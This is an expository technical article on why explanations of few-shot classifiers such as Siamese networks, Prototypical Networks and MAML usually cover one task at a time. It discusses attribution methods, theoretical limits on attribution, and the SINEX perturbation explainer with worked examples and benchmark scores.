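# Explaining few-shot learners: why explanations cover one task at a time, and attempts to make them general

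## Few-shot learning and the two scopes of explanation

Few-shot learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model sorts inputs into categories absent from its training data, using only a few labelled examples of each. IEEE's overview *Few shot learning* gives the usual number as between one and twenty. The approach is useful when examples are scarce, as when a hospital has only a handful of scans of a rare disease or a factory that makes a product in small runs has photographed few defects. An ordinary neural network has millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and ten pictures are too few to determine their values. A network retrained on those ten pictures would fit them closely but fail on new ones. Few-shot learners avoid this by using structure learned from many earlier classification problems.

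People who rely on such a model often want to know why it gave a particular answer. Researchers have built tools that mark the parts of the input that mattered, but these tools usually explain one answer at a time.

### One task from start to finish

*Explaining Siamese networks in few-shot learning* (Fedele, Guidotti and Pedreschi, 2024) opens with a bird example. The support set consists of five labelled photographs, one each of a rose-breasted grosbeak, an eared grebe, a summer tanager, a Carolina wren and a Canada warbler. The model has to assign a sixth, unlabelled photograph, the query, to one of these five species. A task with C classes and k labelled examples of each is called C-way k-shot, so this one is 5-way 1-shot.

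The model pairs the query x with each support photograph sᵢ in turn and outputs a similarity score, sim(x, sᵢ), between 0 and 1. Suppose the scores are 0.81 for the grosbeak, 0.06 for the grebe, 0.64 for the tanager, 0.12 for the wren and 0.09 for the warbler (invented numbers). The model returns the label of the photograph with the highest score, here "rose-breasted grosbeak". It always returns one of the five labels, even if the query shows a sixth species. Some networks, including the bird network of Fedele and colleagues, output distances instead, and the predicted label is then the one with the smallest distance. Their speaker-recognition task does use similarity scores. In one example, the recording by the correct speaker scored 0.93 and two of the wrong ones scored 0.25 and 0.45.

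Fedele and colleagues trained the bird network on 50 species and tested it on five others. Its accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks averaged 72%, compared with 20% for guessing, and ranged from 55% to 85% across the individual test species.

Many few-shot learners train on problems of the same shape. The training procedure draws a few classes from a large labelled collection, splits their examples into a support set and some queries, measures the error on the queries and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It repeats this with new training tasks for thousands of rounds. *Toward Green and Human-Like Artificial Intelligence* (Tsoumplekas, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as finding the weights that minimise query error, given the support set, averaged over all training tasks. The value of training this way is in some dispute. In later work cited by IEEE, a plain classifier trained on all the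 training classes at once, followed by a simple nearest-average rule, matched or beat many learners trained task by task.

### The learners that recur

A Siamese network uses the same encoder to turn each of two inputs into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A further layer measures the distance between the two embeddings and converts it into a similarity score. The network trains on pairs of inputs, with a target score of 1 if both belong to the same class and 0 if they do not. *Siamese Neural Networks for One-shot Image Recognition* (Kricheli, 2021) recounts how Koch, Zemel and Salakhutdinov applied the design to one-shot image recognition in 2015. Because no output stands for a particular class, the same network can handle species it never trained on. The bird network is a variant with three branches. In training, it takes an input, a second input of the same class and a third of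 another class. Training adjusts the weights until the embeddings of the mismatched pair are further apart than those of the matched pair by a set margin.

In a Siamese network the distance is typically a fixed formula. *Learning to Compare* (Sung, Yang and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with a second trained network. Its Relation Network embeds the query and a support example, stacks the two embeddings and feeds them to a "relation module", which outputs a score between 0 and 1. A 5-way task yields five scores, even with several examples per class, because the network first adds up the embeddings within each class. This makes the result harder to explain than one based on a short distance formula, because the learned comparison is another network that needs explaining.

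Prototypical Networks go the other way and keep the comparison as simple as possible. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, average the support embeddings of each class into a single point, the prototype cₖ, and assign the query to the class with the nearest prototype. The probability of class k for a query x is

p(k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), cₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(f(x), cⱼ)),

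where f is the encoder and d a distance. With squared Euclidean distance this is equivalent to a linear classifier on the embedding, with weights 2cₖ for class k, so each support set produces a linear classifier of its own. On miniImageNet, a standard benchmark of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes, the method reached 49.4% on 5-way 1-shot tasks and 68.2% with five examples per class.

All three of these designs leave the weights alone once training is over. MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, changes them for every task. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, look for starting weights θ from which one or a few small corrections suffice. Given a new task with error L on its support set, the learner computes

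θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ),

that is, it moves the weights a short step of size α in the direction that reduces the error, and classifies the query with θ′. During training the procedure takes such a step for each of a batch of training tasks, measures the error of the adjusted weights on fresh examples, and then shifts θ so that the next round of adjustments will work better. After adaptation to the bird task the network has different weights from the ones it would have after adaptation to, say, five letters of an alphabet. An explanation computed on the adapted network describes θ′.

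With language models, the support set goes into the prompt as text, and the model's weights do not change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) typically gave GPT-3 10 to 100 demonstrations, each an input with its correct output, followed by a new input to complete. On TriviaQA, a dataset of quiz questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a full set. The paper notes that this resembles older few-shot learning because both draw on a broad range of earlier tasks, which here are implicit in the training text. It leaves open whether the model learns the new task from the demonstrations or recognises a pattern from training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards the latter and describes the practice as a way to activate knowledge acquired in pre-training. According to IEEE, this kind of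 prompting has displaced much of the earlier work in practice.

### Attribution by perturbation and by gradients

Attribution scores each part of an input by how much it raised or lowered an output. These scores form a heatmap when drawn over an image.

The more direct way to compute them is perturbation, which means hiding a part of the image, running the model again and recording the change in the score. The support photograph of the grosbeak has an invented score of 0.81. If covering the red breast with a grey patch lowers the score to 0.40, the breast contributed +0.41. If covering a leafy branch behind the bird instead raises the score from 0.81 to 0.84, the branch contributed −0.03. Repeating this for every region fills in the heatmap. SINEX, which Fedele and colleagues built for Siamese networks, works in roughly this way.

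Perturbation needs no access to the model's internals, but it has drawbacks. A bird with a grey rectangle on its chest resembles nothing in the training data, so the rectangle itself may cause part of the drop in score. Hiding one region at a time also misses cases where one region can substitute for another. If either of two red patches is enough for a high score, covering just one changes little, and both appear unimportant. The number of runs also grows quickly, with 56 extra runs for a photograph cut into 56 regions and 280 for a support set of five.

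Gradient methods need only a forward and a backward pass through the network. They use the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel or internal feature, which measures how strongly the output would respond to a very small change there. This differs from the effect of removing the pixel or feature. When a score is already close to 1, its gradient may be nearly zero, even though the score would drop sharply without the breast. Gradients also require access to the weights, which the owner of a commercial model may not grant.

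Four tools come up again and again in this literature:

- LIME hides random combinations of parts and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the resulting outputs around one input.
- SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory and averages what a part adds to the output over many combinations of the other parts.
- Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late convolutional layer and adds them up into a coarse heatmap.
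- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, under fixed rules until every input feature holds a share.

Researchers developed these tools mainly for models that take one input and return one answer, whereas a few-shot score comes from a comparison. Some of the tools therefore need adapting. In his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Few-Shot Metric Learning*, Fedele (2026) could apply Grad-CAM and LRP unchanged but had to adapt LIME and Integrated Gradients to work on the full architecture.

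All of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a trained model without changing it. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that such an explanation may not follow the true rationale of the prediction. Faithfulness measures how closely it does. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model at design time, which improves faithfulness but can reduce accuracy.

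### Local and global explanation

Mumuni and Mumuni also make the usual distinction between local explanations, which account for an individual prediction, and global ones, which give insight into the model's behaviour in general. The heatmaps of the bird task are local, while a finding that the model matches birds mainly by colour would be global.

"In general" is too loose to test, however. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) more precisely defines an explanation as a simple, readable model that closely approximates the opaque one "on a suitable region of the input space". On this view, local and global explanations differ in the size of the region, which may be the neighbourhood of one input or everything the model will handle. Anyone who offers a global explanation should therefore state the region, because otherwise nobody can tell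 what would count as a counterexample.

For an ordinary classifier with fixed categories, the region is a set of inputs. For a few-shot learner it has to be a set of tasks, because the output depends on the support set as well as the query. Fedele and colleagues had 60 photographs of each bird species. With five test species, there are 60⁵ possible 1-shot support sets, about 778 million, and each leaves 295 photographs that could serve as the query. That makes roughly 229 billion tasks from 300 photographs, and adding more species or more examples per class would increase the number.

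The claim that the model classifies by colour may hold whenever the support set includes both a grosbeak and a tanager, but fail among five brown sparrows. A claim with a stated range might be that in at least nine out of ten 1-shot tasks drawn at random from these five species, hiding the red areas of the winning support photograph lowers its score. Anyone with the model and the photographs could check that. The result may not carry over to a birdwatcher's queries, which will favour common species, so a claim that holds for nine tasks in ten under even sampling may hold for far fewer of hers.

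Authors use "global" for different scopes. In *Self-learn to Explain Siamese Networks Robustly*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) derive what they call a global invariance and use it to stabilize the local explanations of particular query–reference pairs. Fedele and colleagues describe the invariant features as belonging to an individual object and holding across the comparisons involving that object. This scope is broader than one pair but much narrower than the whole model.

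SINEX explanations are strictly local. Fedele and colleagues write that their method addresses each task independently, and that a person has to go through many heatmaps to form a broader picture of the network. This leaves open how much a person can learn about the whole model from many single-task explanations.

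## What the definitions imply: why an explanation belongs to one task

Part of the answer follows from the definitions alone. Fedele and colleagues write their explainer as a function,

E = g(f, x, S),

where f is the trained network, x the query, S the support set and E a set of heatmaps, one for each support photograph. An explainer for an ordinary image classifier needs only f and x. Here S is an argument too, so if somebody swaps one support photograph for another, g has to run again and may return something different.

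A global explanation has fewer arguments than a local one. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, describe the move from local to global as dropping the particular instance from the input and requiring the output to hold for every instance. For a few-shot learner, both the instance x and the support set S must be dropped, and the explanation must hold for every combination of the two within the stated range. Four obstacles make this difficult, some much easier to remove than others: output labels that change meaning from task to task, image regions with no common coordinates, heatmaps scaled separately for each task and, in MAML, weights that change with the support set.

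### Labels, regions, scales and weights

In a 5-way task, MAML has five output units. Unit 3 stands for the summer tanager if the tanager came third in the support set, and for some other species in the next task. *Global Convergence and Generalization Bound of Gradient-Based Meta-Learning with Deep Neural Nets* (2020) points out that this order is arbitrary, and it is often randomised deliberately. If unit 3 meant "tanager" in every training task, the network could learn to recognise tanagers without using the support set. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) describes this failure, in which a single unchanging model solves all the training tasks and then adapts poorly to new classes. Shuffling the labels prevents this because the labels then conflict across tasks, as *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) puts it, and no single classifier can get them all right. The statement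 "the red breast is evidence for unit 3" therefore applies to only one task.

How much this matters depends on the learner. A Siamese network compares the query with each support photograph in the same way whatever its position in the list, so changing the order only reorders the scores, and an analyst can label the heatmap "grosbeak" instead of "slot 1". MAML's five output units start from different weights, so the same photographs in a different order can lead to different adapted weights. Labelling by species is also limited, because later support sets will include species the learner has not seen. A list of each species' telltale features would not cover these, so a general explanation has to describe how the model compares photographs, for instance that it matches them by colour.

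Adding up SINEX's scores for an image region over many tasks is meaningless because SINEX segments each support photograph separately. Region 24 may be a bird's breast in one photograph and a leaf in another. A fixed grid would give all photographs the same coordinates, but the bird would still be in a different square each time. Fedele and colleagues also decided against fixed windows because a feature's measured contribution can change with window size.

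Inputs with named features avoid the problem. Fossemò and colleagues explained networks that had learned people's preferences among recipes, describing each recipe by properties such as its classes of ingredients. An ingredient class means the same in every recipe, so they could use the same kind of rules to approximate a network locally and globally. Spectrograms, which plot a sound's intensity by time and frequency, partly avoid the problem, because a frequency such as 2,000 hertz means the same in every recording even though the regions differ in shape.

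The scale of the heatmaps is the easiest obstacle to remove. SINEX rescales contributions within each task, so the darkest red may represent a contribution of 0.41 in one task and 0.05 in another. Anyone who runs the explainer can save the raw differences instead. But some methods measure contributions against a baseline, which is one or more reference inputs, and changing the baseline changes the raw numbers too. SHAP commonly takes its baseline from the training data. Fedele and colleagues write that their setting does not allow this, and they fill hidden regions with a fixed neutral value, grey for the bird images.

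With MAML, the model under explanation is itself a product of the task. Mitsuka, Golestan and colleagues (2025), in *TLXML*, describe adaptation as an algorithm that takes a task and the shared parameters and returns adapted weights. If θ′(S) stands for those weights, the explanation becomes

E = g(f with weights θ′(S), x, S),

and S appears twice. An analyst can keep θ′ fixed and hide parts of the query, which shows how the finished classifier reads that photograph. She can also hide part of a support photograph and repeat the adaptation, which shows how the example shaped the classifier. The results need not agree, and both hold only for this S. Mitsuka and colleagues describe the final behaviour as highly sensitive to the support set, and to the earlier training tasks as well.

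The weights need not all change equally between tasks. *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory* (2017) reports that a related method, tested on tasks with permuted labels, learned to keep the lower layers nearly constant and let the output layer vary. In a learner like that, a description of what an early layer detects could still apply to the next task, but a description of the output layer could not. Those tasks had more data than few-shot tasks do, so the layers that change may be different when MAML adapts to five photographs.

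### Pair, class and task

Few-shot learners also differ in how much of the support set a score depends on. A Siamese score depends on very little of it. The contribution of a region r in support photograph sᵢ is

a(r) = sim(x, sᵢ) − sim(x, sᵢ without r),

and the other four support photographs do not occur in the formula. The same is true of the three-branch bird network, which measures the distance for each pair independently. The raw attribution is thus local to a pair, and it stays the same in every task that contains the pair. The rest of the support set comes in later, when SINEX rescales the heatmaps and when the model picks the best score.

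The choice can make a large difference. In the invented numbers used earlier, hiding the grosbeak's red breast lowered its score from 0.81 to 0.40. The tanager scored 0.64, so without the breast the model would have answered "summer tanager". If a duck that scores 0.10 replaces the tanager, hiding the breast still lowers the grosbeak's score by 0.41, but the grosbeak wins with 0.40 against 0.12 for the wren. The breast gets the same attribution in both tasks, even though hiding it changes the answer only in the first. This is because the attribution explains the grosbeak's score, which depends on a single pair, whereas the model's choice of grosbeak also depends on the other classes in the task.

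Matching Networks, which *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) introduced, bring the support set in a little earlier. Their training procedure also keeps the network from learning a fixed link between a category and a label, as *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains. In the simplest version, which *User Intent Classification using Memory Networks* (2017) sets out, each support example gets the weight

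a(x, sᵢ) = exp(c(f(x), g(sᵢ))) / Σⱼ exp(c(f(x), g(sⱼ))),

where f and g are encoders and c is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The probability of a class is the sum of its examples' weights. The numerator concerns one pair, but the denominator runs over the whole support set. If the five bird scores were cosine similarities, hiding the breast would lower the probability of "grosbeak" by 0.079 with the tanager present and by 0.085 with the duck in its place. An analyst can still recover a pair-local attribution by reading off c before the division.

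That solution doesn't work if the embeddings themselves depend on the support set. *Memory Matching Networks for One-Shot Image Recognition* (2018) writes the support set into a memory and uses it to embed both the query and the support photographs. The network still compares embeddings, but the embedding of the grosbeak depends on which other birds are in the support set. A learner that works by comparison can therefore be local to the task at every stage, including the embedding.

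Prototypical Networks couple the examples of a class. With k examples, the prototype c is the average of k embeddings. Suppose that hiding a patch in one support photograph shifts that photograph's embedding by δ. The prototype then shifts by δ/k, and the squared distance to the query changes by

−(2/k) u·δ + ‖δ‖²/k², where u = f(x) − c.

The other examples of the class enter through u, and they can reverse the sign of the change in distance. Suppose embeddings lie on a line, with the query at 0 and one support photograph at 4, and hiding the bird's red breast in that photograph moves it to 6. If the second photograph of the species lies at 4, the prototype moves from 4 to 5 and the squared distance grows from 16 to 25, so the breast was helping the match. If the second photograph lies at −8, the prototype moves from −2 to −1 and the squared distance shrinks from 4 to 1, so the breast was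 hurting the match. With one example per class, the distance is again local to a pair. Relation Networks add up the embeddings of a class before comparing them with the query, so their scores, like distances to a prototype, are local to the class.

MAML's correction step adapts the weights using the error on the whole support set, so a change to the wren's photograph can alter the score for "grosbeak". In *MAML is a Noisy Contrastive Learner in Classification*, Kao, Chiu and Chen (2021) explain that training with MAML pulls the features of a query towards those of support examples in the same class and pushes them away from those in other classes. They confirmed this effect by measuring cosine similarities. The features that an explainer later inspects therefore depend partly on the wrong classes.

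The five bird species of the test set, with 60 photographs each, give an idea of what these differences amount to.

| What someone wants to explain | What it depends on | Different cases among the 300 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| A Siamese score | the query and one support photograph | 300 × 299 = 89,700 |
| The distance to a prototype, five examples per class | the query and the five photographs of one class | about 8.1 billion |
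| The answer in a 5-way 1-shot task, or any score after MAML's adaptation to it | the query and the whole support set | 60⁵ × 295, about 229 billion |
| The same with five examples per class | the query and 25 photographs | about 1.3 × 10³⁶ |

Each Siamese pair recurs in roughly 13 million of the 229 billion tasks, but its raw attribution has to be computed only once. Fedele and colleagues report that SINEX takes 0.08 minutes on average to explain a bird task, which contains five pairs. At that pace, computing the attributions for all 89,700 pairs would take about a day, while explaining every task separately would take some 35,000 years. Doubling the number of photographs of each species would multiply the number of pairs by four and the number of 1-shot tasks by about 64.

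This ranking is an inference from the formulas. It suggests that the single-task limit comes partly from how SINEX presents its results. The raw attributions for a Siamese network are more reusable than the finished heatmaps.

A general claim can also be checked without trying every possible task. For example, testing the claim "hiding the red areas lowers the winning score in nine tasks out of ten" on 1,000 tasks drawn at random would give the true share to within about two percentage points. The precision would be much the same with 10³⁶ tasks to draw from. But random sampling cannot supply the claim itself, and the obvious way to get one, averaging the attributions, can go badly wrong.

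### How an average can hide a rule

Suppose a Siamese network has learned a single rule, that the colours must match (the numbers are again invented). When the red patch of a support photograph is hidden, the score is 0.5. When the patch is visible, the score rises to 0.9 for a red query and falls to 0.1 for a brown one, so the patch contributes +0.4 or −0.4. Over equal numbers of red and brown queries, its mean contribution is 0, the same as that of a patch of sky the network ignores, even though the network applied the colour rule every time. Averaging over more tasks would make the estimate more precise, but the mean would still be 0.

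If a share p of the queries is red, the mean is 0.4(2p − 1), so it depends on the mix of queries as well as on the network. With five equally common species, one of them red, p is 0.2 and the mean is −0.24. An analyst might conclude that red counts against a match. If she looked only at the photographs that won, she would find +0.4 for the red patch and conclude the opposite. Over an even mix, the contributions cancel exactly only if they are equal and opposite, but unequal contributions also mislead. Contributions of +0.4 and −0.1 average +0.15, which looks as if red generally counts slightly in favour of a match.

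Averaging the absolute values gives 0.4, which shows that the patch matters. But a network with the opposite rule, that the colours must differ, would also give 0.4. To find the rule, the analyst has to sort the tasks by the colour of the query and average within each group. She can do this only if she suspects that colour matters and knows the colour of both photographs. SINEX heatmaps cover only the support photographs, and Fedele and colleagues list linking regions of those photographs to regions of the query as future work. An algorithm that averages over tasks has the same problem unless it first finds the right grouping.

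### What theory says about local attributions

All of this takes each attribution at face value. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that even a single attribution can support less than people commonly infer from it. They study methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input x and its average output over the baseline μ:

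Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ.

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, have both properties.

Two models can have the same attribution but respond differently to a change in the input. Suppose each model has one feature, the redness of the breast, which is 0 in the baseline and 0.5 in the photograph. Model A's output equals the redness. Model B's output rises from 0 to 0.8 at redness 0.3, then falls, passing through 0.5 at redness 0.5. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for both models, but a redder breast would raise A's output and lower B's.

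The theorem generalises this. A user sees only the attribution of a feature and has to decide between two behaviours near x, such as "rising" and "falling". Her specificity is the probability that she correctly accepts "rising" when it is true, and her sensitivity the probability that she correctly rejects it when the truth is "falling", each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

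specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and a coin toss does as well as that. In the proof they take any local behaviour and any attribution value and construct a model that has both, by bending the model far from x, where part of the baseline lies.

The result requires some room around x, a baseline that extends outside the neighbourhood in question, and a family of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. The result does not apply to linear models, or to gradients when the question is about a sufficiently small change, because a gradient does not depend on what the model does far away.

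A theorem about the worst-case model might matter little in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran tests on eight datasets. They trained ten networks for each dataset and compared the conclusions that attributions suggested with what happened when they varied a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. LIME and gradient methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images none of the methods clearly beat chance. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times to answer it.

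The theorem is about functions of one input, so applying it to few-shot models takes an extra step. If the query and the rest of the support set are held fixed, the score is a function of one support photograph. But a Siamese score stays between 0 and 1 and is highest when the two photographs are identical, so a proof would have to show that the family of such functions is still rich enough. This seems likely for a large encoder, but it does not follow from the theorem. If it holds, the result would cover Integrated Gradients applied to one support photograph. It would not cover basic SINEX, because SINEX hides one region at a time and is not complete. When regions can substitute for each other, their contributions do not add up to their joint effect. SINEX comes close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, as long as the reader takes a contribution to mean only the effect of painting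 one region grey.

Bassan and colleagues ask whether exact local explanations can be combined into a global one. The models they study take n yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no answer. A local sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the model's answer for one input, whatever values the other features take. A global sufficient reason does this for every input. A local contrastive reason is a set of features that could change the answer if they changed. The paper proves that the smallest set sharing at least one feature with every local contrastive reason is also the smallest global sufficient reason. For example, if the contrastive reasons across all inputs are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, then {2, 4} is such a set.

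Unlike numbers, sets of features do not cancel out. Suppose we describe each pair of photographs by three features: whether the query is red, whether the support photograph is red, and whether there is a branch in the picture. If the rule is that the colours must match, changing either colour changes the answer, so the method returns both colours and leaves out the branch. This partly recovers what the average lost. But the method returns the same set if the rule is that the colours must differ, so someone still has to find out how the two colours together determine the answer.

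Whether a global reason is harder to compute than a local one depends on the model. For a perceptron, a linear model with a threshold, a fast algorithm finds the smallest local sufficient reason, but the global problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. For decision trees, there is a fast algorithm for the global problem but no known one for the local problem. Both problems are hard for neural networks, but the local one belongs to a class that most theorists believe is even harder. The local problem can be harder partly because a model has exactly one global sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed, while a single input can have exponentially many such local reasons. These results concern exact answers in the worst case, so good approximations may still be possible.

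In principle, a few-shot task fits this framework, since the query and the support photographs can be joined into one long input. For the bird network, that input is six images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 903,168 numbers. Bassan and colleagues say that many of their results extend from yes-or-no features to real numbers, but the models they analyse are perceptrons, decision diagrams and standard multi-layer networks, which lack the comparison step of a Siamese network. A larger problem is that "every input" includes meaningless noise and birds in every possible position. A set of pixels that determines the answer in all those cases would probably include nearly every pixel, and so explain nothing.

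In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) describe an algorithm whose local explanations all come from one decision tree that approximates the whole model. Each explanation is a short list of features whose values in the given input almost always determine the model's answer. The algorithm finds the list by following one path through the tree. The tree may be far too large to build, so the algorithm computes only the branches it needs. Because the explanations share a tree, someone who collects several can begin to see its top levels.

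For the colour rule, the tree might test the query's colour and then the support photograph's. One of its four paths would be "query red, support red: match", and another "query brown, support red: no match". Each explanation therefore includes the conditions that averaging discarded. The guarantee holds for most inputs, and it assumes yes-or-no features with every combination equally likely, which is far from true of photographs. The method also needs features that mean the same thing in every input, such as "query red" but not "region 24".

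## Perturbation experiments on single tasks

Before SINEX, most explainers of Siamese networks dealt only with the encoder. Fedele and colleagues review several of them. Zhang and colleagues (2019), whose network finds sounds from vocal imitations, picked neurons at random from each layer and computed the input patterns that excite them most. Acconcjaioco and Ntalampiras (2020), whose network identifies birds by their calls, plotted how each layer transforms a spectrogram and took the last layer as the explanation. These pictures show what the encoder responds to, but not whether a feature raises or lowers the similarity score.

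In *Explainable Image Similarity*, Livieris, Pintelas and colleagues (2023) compute a similarity score for two images and independently run Grad-CAM on the encoder's last convolutional layer. They test this on flowers, skin lesions and photographs of Airbnb homes. They also produce a second, "counterfactual" heatmap by replacing the output y with 1 − y. This reverses the sign of every gradient, so the heatmap highlights the regions that push the output in the opposite direction.

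Utkin and colleagues (2020) trained an extra network to turn embeddings back into inputs. They then made small random changes to the features on which two embeddings most agreed or differed, and looked at how the reconstructions changed. The method requires access to the training data, which the user of a few-shot learner may not have.

Fedele and colleagues object that such methods bypass the layers that compute the similarity score. A Siamese encoder gives the grosbeak photograph the same embedding in every task, so a heatmap of the encoder's response is the same whether the query is another grosbeak or a brown wren. But the red breast may raise the score in one comparison and lower it in the other.

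This objection applies more to how people have used the tools than to the tools themselves. Grad-CAM differentiates an output that the analyst chooses. If that output is the similarity score, the derivative runs back through the distance layer and depends on both images. Livieris and colleagues' formula differentiates "the model's output", so their heatmaps may well reflect the comparison. Tummala and Suresh (2023) explicitly used the distance layer to weight the encoder's last feature maps.

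Fedele points out in *Explain and Interpret Few-Shot Learning* (2023) that LIME, which treats the model as a closed box, accepts only one input by default. To use it on a Siamese network, a programmer has to join the network's two input images into one, make sure LIME segments them correctly, and separate them again before each run of the network.

### How SINEX builds a heatmap

SINEX leaves the query as it is and hides parts of the support photographs. For a support photograph sᵢ it proceeds as follows:

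1. Run the network on the query and sᵢ and record the score v.
2. Cut sᵢ into segments with a standard image-segmentation algorithm.
3. Replace one segment with a neutral value, run the network again and record the new score u. An alternative version replaces everything except that segment.
4. Take the difference v − u, weight it by the size of the segment and enter it in the heatmap.
5. Repeat this for every segment and every support photograph, then put all the heatmaps of the task on a common colour scale.

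SINEX's neutral value is grey for the bird photographs, white for handwriting and −80 decibels, practically silence, for spectrograms. The user picks the segmentation algorithm. Fedele and colleagues recommend trying several and judging the results by eye. On the birds, they rejected two that cut the photograph into near-squares. With the three-branch bird network, SINEX puts the support photograph in the slot for the matching example and ignores the other. Segments that support the match make the distance smaller, so SINEX reverses the colours to keep those segments red.

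This example uses the grosbeak photograph, with its invented score of 0.81, cut into only three segments. In the table, each difference is multiplied by the segment's share of the picture, the simplest way to weight by size.

| Segment | Share of picture | Score with it hidden | Difference | Difference × share | Score with only this segment visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 20% | 0.40 | +0.41 | +0.082 | 0.73 |
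| Head | 10% | 0.71 | +0.10 | +0.010 | 0.43 |
| Leaves | 70% | 0.84 | −0.03 | −0.021 | 0.05 |

Hiding the head changes the score more than three times as much as hiding the leaves. But after weighting by area, the leaves have the larger value because they cover seven times the area. Dividing by area would instead favour small segments. The colours of a heatmap therefore depend on how segments are weighted as well as on the network.

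The colors also depend on the other photographs in the task. SINEX sets the darkest red to the largest positive contribution anywhere in the task and the darkest blue to the largest negative one. Say the tanager's red body fills 40% of its photograph, and hiding it lowers the tanager's score from 0.64 to 0.14. Its weighted contribution is then 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the grosbeak's breast, at 0.082, is a pale red at 41% of full strength. If a duck with no contribution above 0.02 replaces the tanager, the grosbeak's breast becomes the darkest red in the task, although its contribution is still 0.082.

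Here the heatmap colours run opposite to the breast's effect on the answer. The breast is pale in the task with the tanager, which is the only task where hiding it changes the answer. Fedele and colleagues intended the colour scale for comparing heatmaps within a task and say that it allows only relative comparisons across tasks.

### Hiding several segments together

The coalition variant, SINEXC, handles segments that can stand in for each other, such as two red patches when either one is enough for a high score. It hides each segment together with a random selection of others, 200 times per segment in the experiments, and subtracts the mean of the resulting scores from v. Some of these selections hide both patches, which lowers the score.

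The formula can credit a segment with the effect of the segments hidden alongside it, as the three-segment photograph shows. Each segment can be hidden with either of the other two, so there are two coalitions per segment. If SINEXC hides the leaves and the breast, only the head remains and the score is 0.43. If it hides the leaves and the head, only the breast remains and the score is 0.73. The mean is 0.58, so the leaves receive a contribution of 0.81 − 0.58 = +0.23. But hiding the leaves never lowers the score in this example. It raises the score from 0.40 to 0.43 when the breast is already hidden, and from 0.71 to 0.73 when the head is. The whole +0.23 comes from hiding the other segments. By the same calculation, the breast gets +0.57 and the head +0.42, so the order is right, but the leaves' contribution should be negative.

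The Shapley value avoids this by comparing each coalition with the same coalition minus the segment being scored, whereas SINEXC compares each coalition with the complete photograph. With 56 segments and many random draws, the other segments in the coalitions should add roughly the same amount to every segment's score. Weighting by size then multiplies this shared amount by a different factor for each segment, which can also change the segments' ranking.

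This may partly explain why bigger coalitions did not help. Fedele and colleagues varied the share of extra segments that SINEXC hides and found that, on every dataset except the bird one, its results got worse as the share grew. The best settings hid only 10% to 30% of the other segments. SINEXC also took about 78 seconds for a bird task, compared with 5 seconds for the basic version.

### Insertion and deletion scores

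A heatmap can look sensible and still misidentify the pixels the network relies on. To measure faithfulness, Fedele and colleagues used two tests from Petsiuk and colleagues (2018). The deletion test starts with the complete support example, removes pixels in the heatmap's order of importance, and plots the similarity score against the fraction removed. The deletion score is the area under this curve, which is small if removing the highest-ranked pixels makes the similarity score fall early. The insertion test starts with an empty example and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good heatmap gives a large area.

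If an empty picture scores 0.05, removing the breast from the three-segment photograph removes 20% of the picture and lowers the score from 0.81 to 0.40. Removing the head as well brings the total removed to 30% and the score to 0.05, where it stays when the leaves are removed. With straight lines between these points, the area under the curve is about 0.18. The insertion score for the same order is about 0.73. A heatmap that ranked the leaves first and the breast last would swap the two numbers.

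The 2024 experiments covered five datasets: Omniglot (handwritten characters, which the network had to assign to an alphabet), the bird photographs, FiftyWords (outlines of handwritten words), AudioMNIST (recordings of speakers saying digits) and ESC-50 (environmental sounds). Each network trained on 40 or 50 classes and was tested on five new ones. Mean accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks was between 86% and 93% on the four datasets other than the birds. Fedele and colleagues scored the explainers on 150 tasks per dataset, 30 for each test class, using only tasks the network had solved correctly. Each cell of the table gives the mean insertion score (higher is better), then the mean deletion score (lower is better).

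| Dataset | SINEX, one segment hidden | SINEX, all but one hidden | SINEXC, segment and others hidden | Grad-CAM | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | .42 / .14 | .28 / .32 | .41 / .15 | .13 / .17 | .49 / .52 |
| Birds | .95 / .19 | .44 / .86 | .85 / .24 | .89 / .55 | .78 / .60 |
| FiftyWords | .70 / .18 | .35 / .44 | .70 / .14 | .66 / .16 | .35 / .63 |
| AudioMNIST | .85 / .19 | .42 / .57 | .76 / .19 | .62 / .74 | .85 / .40 |
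| ESC-50 | .88 / .39 | .69 / .66 | .88 / .40 | .73 / .60 | .57 / .32 |

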